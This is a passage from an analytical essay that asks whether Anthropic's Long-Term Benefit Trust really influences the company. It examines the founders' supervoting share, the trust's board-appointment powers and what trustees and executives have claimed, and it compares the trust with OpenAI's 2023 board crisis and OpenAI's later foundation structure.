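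The trust was short of people for this work. From 4 August it had only three trustees, one of whom had just joined, and Kreps, its appointee with the most relevant software background, had already left the board. The best evidence that the trustees took an active part would be a request for information, or a complaint that Anthropic had refused one.

### The founders' 50.1%

The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that Anthropic was preparing to give its founders extra votes for the first time, to help insulate them from outside shareholders. It cited two people familiar with the matter.

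The special share did not affect the trust's seats, but the rule requiring the nominating committee's consent for the seventh director did. For the September charter, loops reported four trust seats and no such condition. If the condition was introduced with the listing, the trust went from freely choosing four of the seven directors to freely choosing three.

It has not been established whether the trustees consented. Anthropic's prospectus cover describes the resulting powers but not how the trust voted. There are two good reasons to think the trustees agreed, at least to the condition on the seventh seat. The trust would normally have had its own class vote on an amendment that harmed its rights, and loops found nothing in the September charter that let other stockholders override the trust. Even converting the trust's stock into ordinary shares required its consent. Stockholders could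 still have used an override in the trust agreement, but that would have taken a very large majority, probably including outside investors who were about to lose influence to the founders.

At least one of the three directors chosen by the trust, Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan, probably cooperated as well by voting for the charter amendment. A board normally has to propose such an amendment, and the trust and the stockholders had each chosen three of the six serving directors. Dario Amodei could not use his tie-breaking vote when he had a conflict of interest, and he appears to have had one over a share that gave him and his co-founders control of the general vote.

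The trustees may have had sensible motives. Without the special share, outside investors would eventually have chosen the three other directors, and some of them might have tried to weaken the trust. The trustees could have preferred to have founders they knew choose those directors. They may also have negotiated something in return. But four freely chosen directors would have been a majority, so the trust didn't need the founders' help to control the board. The condition on the seventh seat made sense for the trust only if the trustees thought the founders' judgement would be worth having in a dispute between the trust and the founders.

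If these inferences are right, the trust had more leverage here than in any of the other company decisions. A refusal would have been hard to override and could have delayed the largest stock offering in history. The trust's consent is inferred, and the clearest evidence of it would be a formal record, either a Class T consent or an amended trust agreement that the trustees had signed.

### What trustees, directors and executives have claimed

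Several people close to Anthropic have described the trust as influential, and all of them have an interest in saying so. According to Anthropic, Shah, who chairs the trust, said in January 2026 that Cuéllar's background would be valuable "as we help Anthropic navigate" a world quickly adopting AI. The statement implies that trustees give useful advice but doesn't identify a decision that the advice changed.

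The company's claims are just as general. Anthropic called the trust "a check" when Bernanke joined, but that description doesn't identify any decision the trust changed. Daniela Amodei's praise for his judgement expressed a hope about a new trustee and didn't describe any advice the company had followed.

The trust elected Narasimhan partly to oversee Anthropic. On his appointment, he said the company was "setting the standard" for how AI should be developed. New directors usually praise the company they are joining, so his comment is little evidence of how he would vote.

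Anthropic's warnings to investors are slightly better evidence, because a company selling shares doesn't want to discourage buyers. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic said in its draft prospectus that its structure could lead to decisions "that may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests". But lawyers write such warnings to cover possible events, so this one doesn't establish that the trust has ever cost investors money.

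A more convincing statement would include a decision, its date and what Anthropic gave up. For example, an executive might say that Anthropic had planned to release a model in March, but the trustees asked for another test and the company waited until May. Former trustees could also speak more freely. Paul Christiano, one of the first five trustees, joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026, according to Stokel-Walker. Because he now has ties to a competitor, he would be more believable than Shah if he said that the trust had improved Anthropic's decisions.

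### What happened at OpenAI

Fortune reports that when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, forcing the directors to reverse their decision. The directors had the legal power to dismiss him, but standing by the decision would have left the company with almost no staff.

Accounts differ on whether this was a dispute about safety. Fortune writes that safety concerns were reportedly part of the reason for the dismissal. According to Stokel-Walker, an independent review instead attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust between Altman and the board. If the review was right, the episode is a poor example of profit overriding a safety decision. It still illustrates how staff and investors can override a board's formal power, because their threat would have worked whatever the directors' reasons were.

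Much of the comparison with OpenAI holds for Anthropic. Its researchers could find work elsewhere within days, and many own stock that would lose value in a crisis. Amazon or Google could try to hire a large part of its staff. If the board dismissed Dario Amodei and the other founders threatened to leave with him, the directors could face the same choice as OpenAI's board did.

The listing adds to that pressure. Anthropic was worth $2.01 trillion when trading began, according to The Korea Times' *What to know about Anthropic's massive IPO as it breaks records* (2026). A 20% fall from that level would be a loss of about $400 billion that everyone involved could see.

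Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, so it could pay its staff through a long crisis without new investors. But he puts its computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, well above the Los Angeles Times' estimate of about $500 billion. On either figure, the company could not sustain a long dispute with its suppliers.

The comparison with OpenAI fails most clearly after the directors give in. OpenAI's directors had no separate body behind them, and most of those who had dismissed Altman lost their seats. If staff at Anthropic forced the trust's three freely chosen directors to resign, the trustees, who are not directors themselves, could elect three replacements the next day. The trustees have no stock to lose and don't manage the protesting employees. Staff could demand that the trustees resign too, but they would then have to overcome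 both the directors and the trustees.

That advantage might not keep a dismissal from being reversed. New directors would still need a fourth vote to pass a motion on a full board, and they would face the same angry staff. The trust is better protected against losing its board seats than against staff opposition.

OpenAI has since given its non-profit overseer more formal power than Anthropic's trust has. As Stokel-Walker explains, the OpenAI Foundation can appoint and remove every director of the commercial company, and its safety committee can halt the release of a model even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Anthropic's trust can do neither. But the foundation's directors have more reason than Anthropic's trustees to be swayed by profits, because the foundation owns 26% of the business and many of them also sit on the commercial board. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor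 of tax law at Loyola Law School, told Stokel-Walker that in such a position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

### Why the trust may not matter

The best argument against the trust's importance is that the founders' preferences can explain almost everything Anthropic has done. They wanted to stay at the frontier, so they dropped a pledge that might have made them pause alone. They objected to some military uses, so they fought the Pentagon. They had legal and commercial reasons to restrict Mythos. Without the trust, the same people would have run the company, probably with a similar set of experienced outsiders on the board.

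Supporters can answer that the trust advised in private or deterred worse decisions, but those explanations are nearly impossible to disprove. Supporters could offer them even if Anthropic had been reckless, by saying it might have been worse without the trust. That the explanations fit Anthropic's actual record is therefore weak evidence that they are true.

The founders' share makes the problem worse. If the trustees could have refused a condition that stopped them from freely choosing a majority of the board, and they accepted it, it is hard to imagine a decision they would resist. Frazier calls the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character" of the trustees. On this view, Anthropic chose capable and decent people who are unlikely to use their power because they trust its founders.

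Competition also limits the trustees' influence. Experts cited by Head Topics warn that open Chinese models with fewer restrictions could push Anthropic to rethink its own restrictions. Trustees can replace a director who supports looser rules, but the new director would face the same competition.

### Why it may matter anyway

Supporters can point out that the trustees are not known to have disagreed with the founders in any of the six cases. The trust could still be valuable as a safeguard in case they do. The Korea Times notes that the trust's influence could let Anthropic choose strategies that don't make investors the most money. That possibility matters even if the founders would have chosen the same strategies so far, because founders can change their minds, leave or die.

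Visible intervention is also a poor measure of success. The independent board of Ben & Jerry's, then owned by Unilever, clearly could affect the business. After the brand decided in 2021 to stop selling in the occupied Palestinian territories, seven American states sold pension investments worth almost $1 billion, according to Fortune. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, complained that the board's members could act "no matter how much damage it would inflict on Unilever". Trustees who settle disagreements quietly may do more good than those who intervene publicly, and may keep their powers for longer.

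The most persuasive evidence that the trust's power matters is the founders' behaviour. They secured 50.1% of the general vote to protect themselves from outside investors, but that vote has no effect on the trust's seats. They or their lawyers also arranged for a committee to approve the trust's seventh director. People rarely negotiate limits on a power they consider worthless, so somebody at Anthropic apparently thought that a trust with four freely chosen directors might one day use them, and wanted to prevent that.
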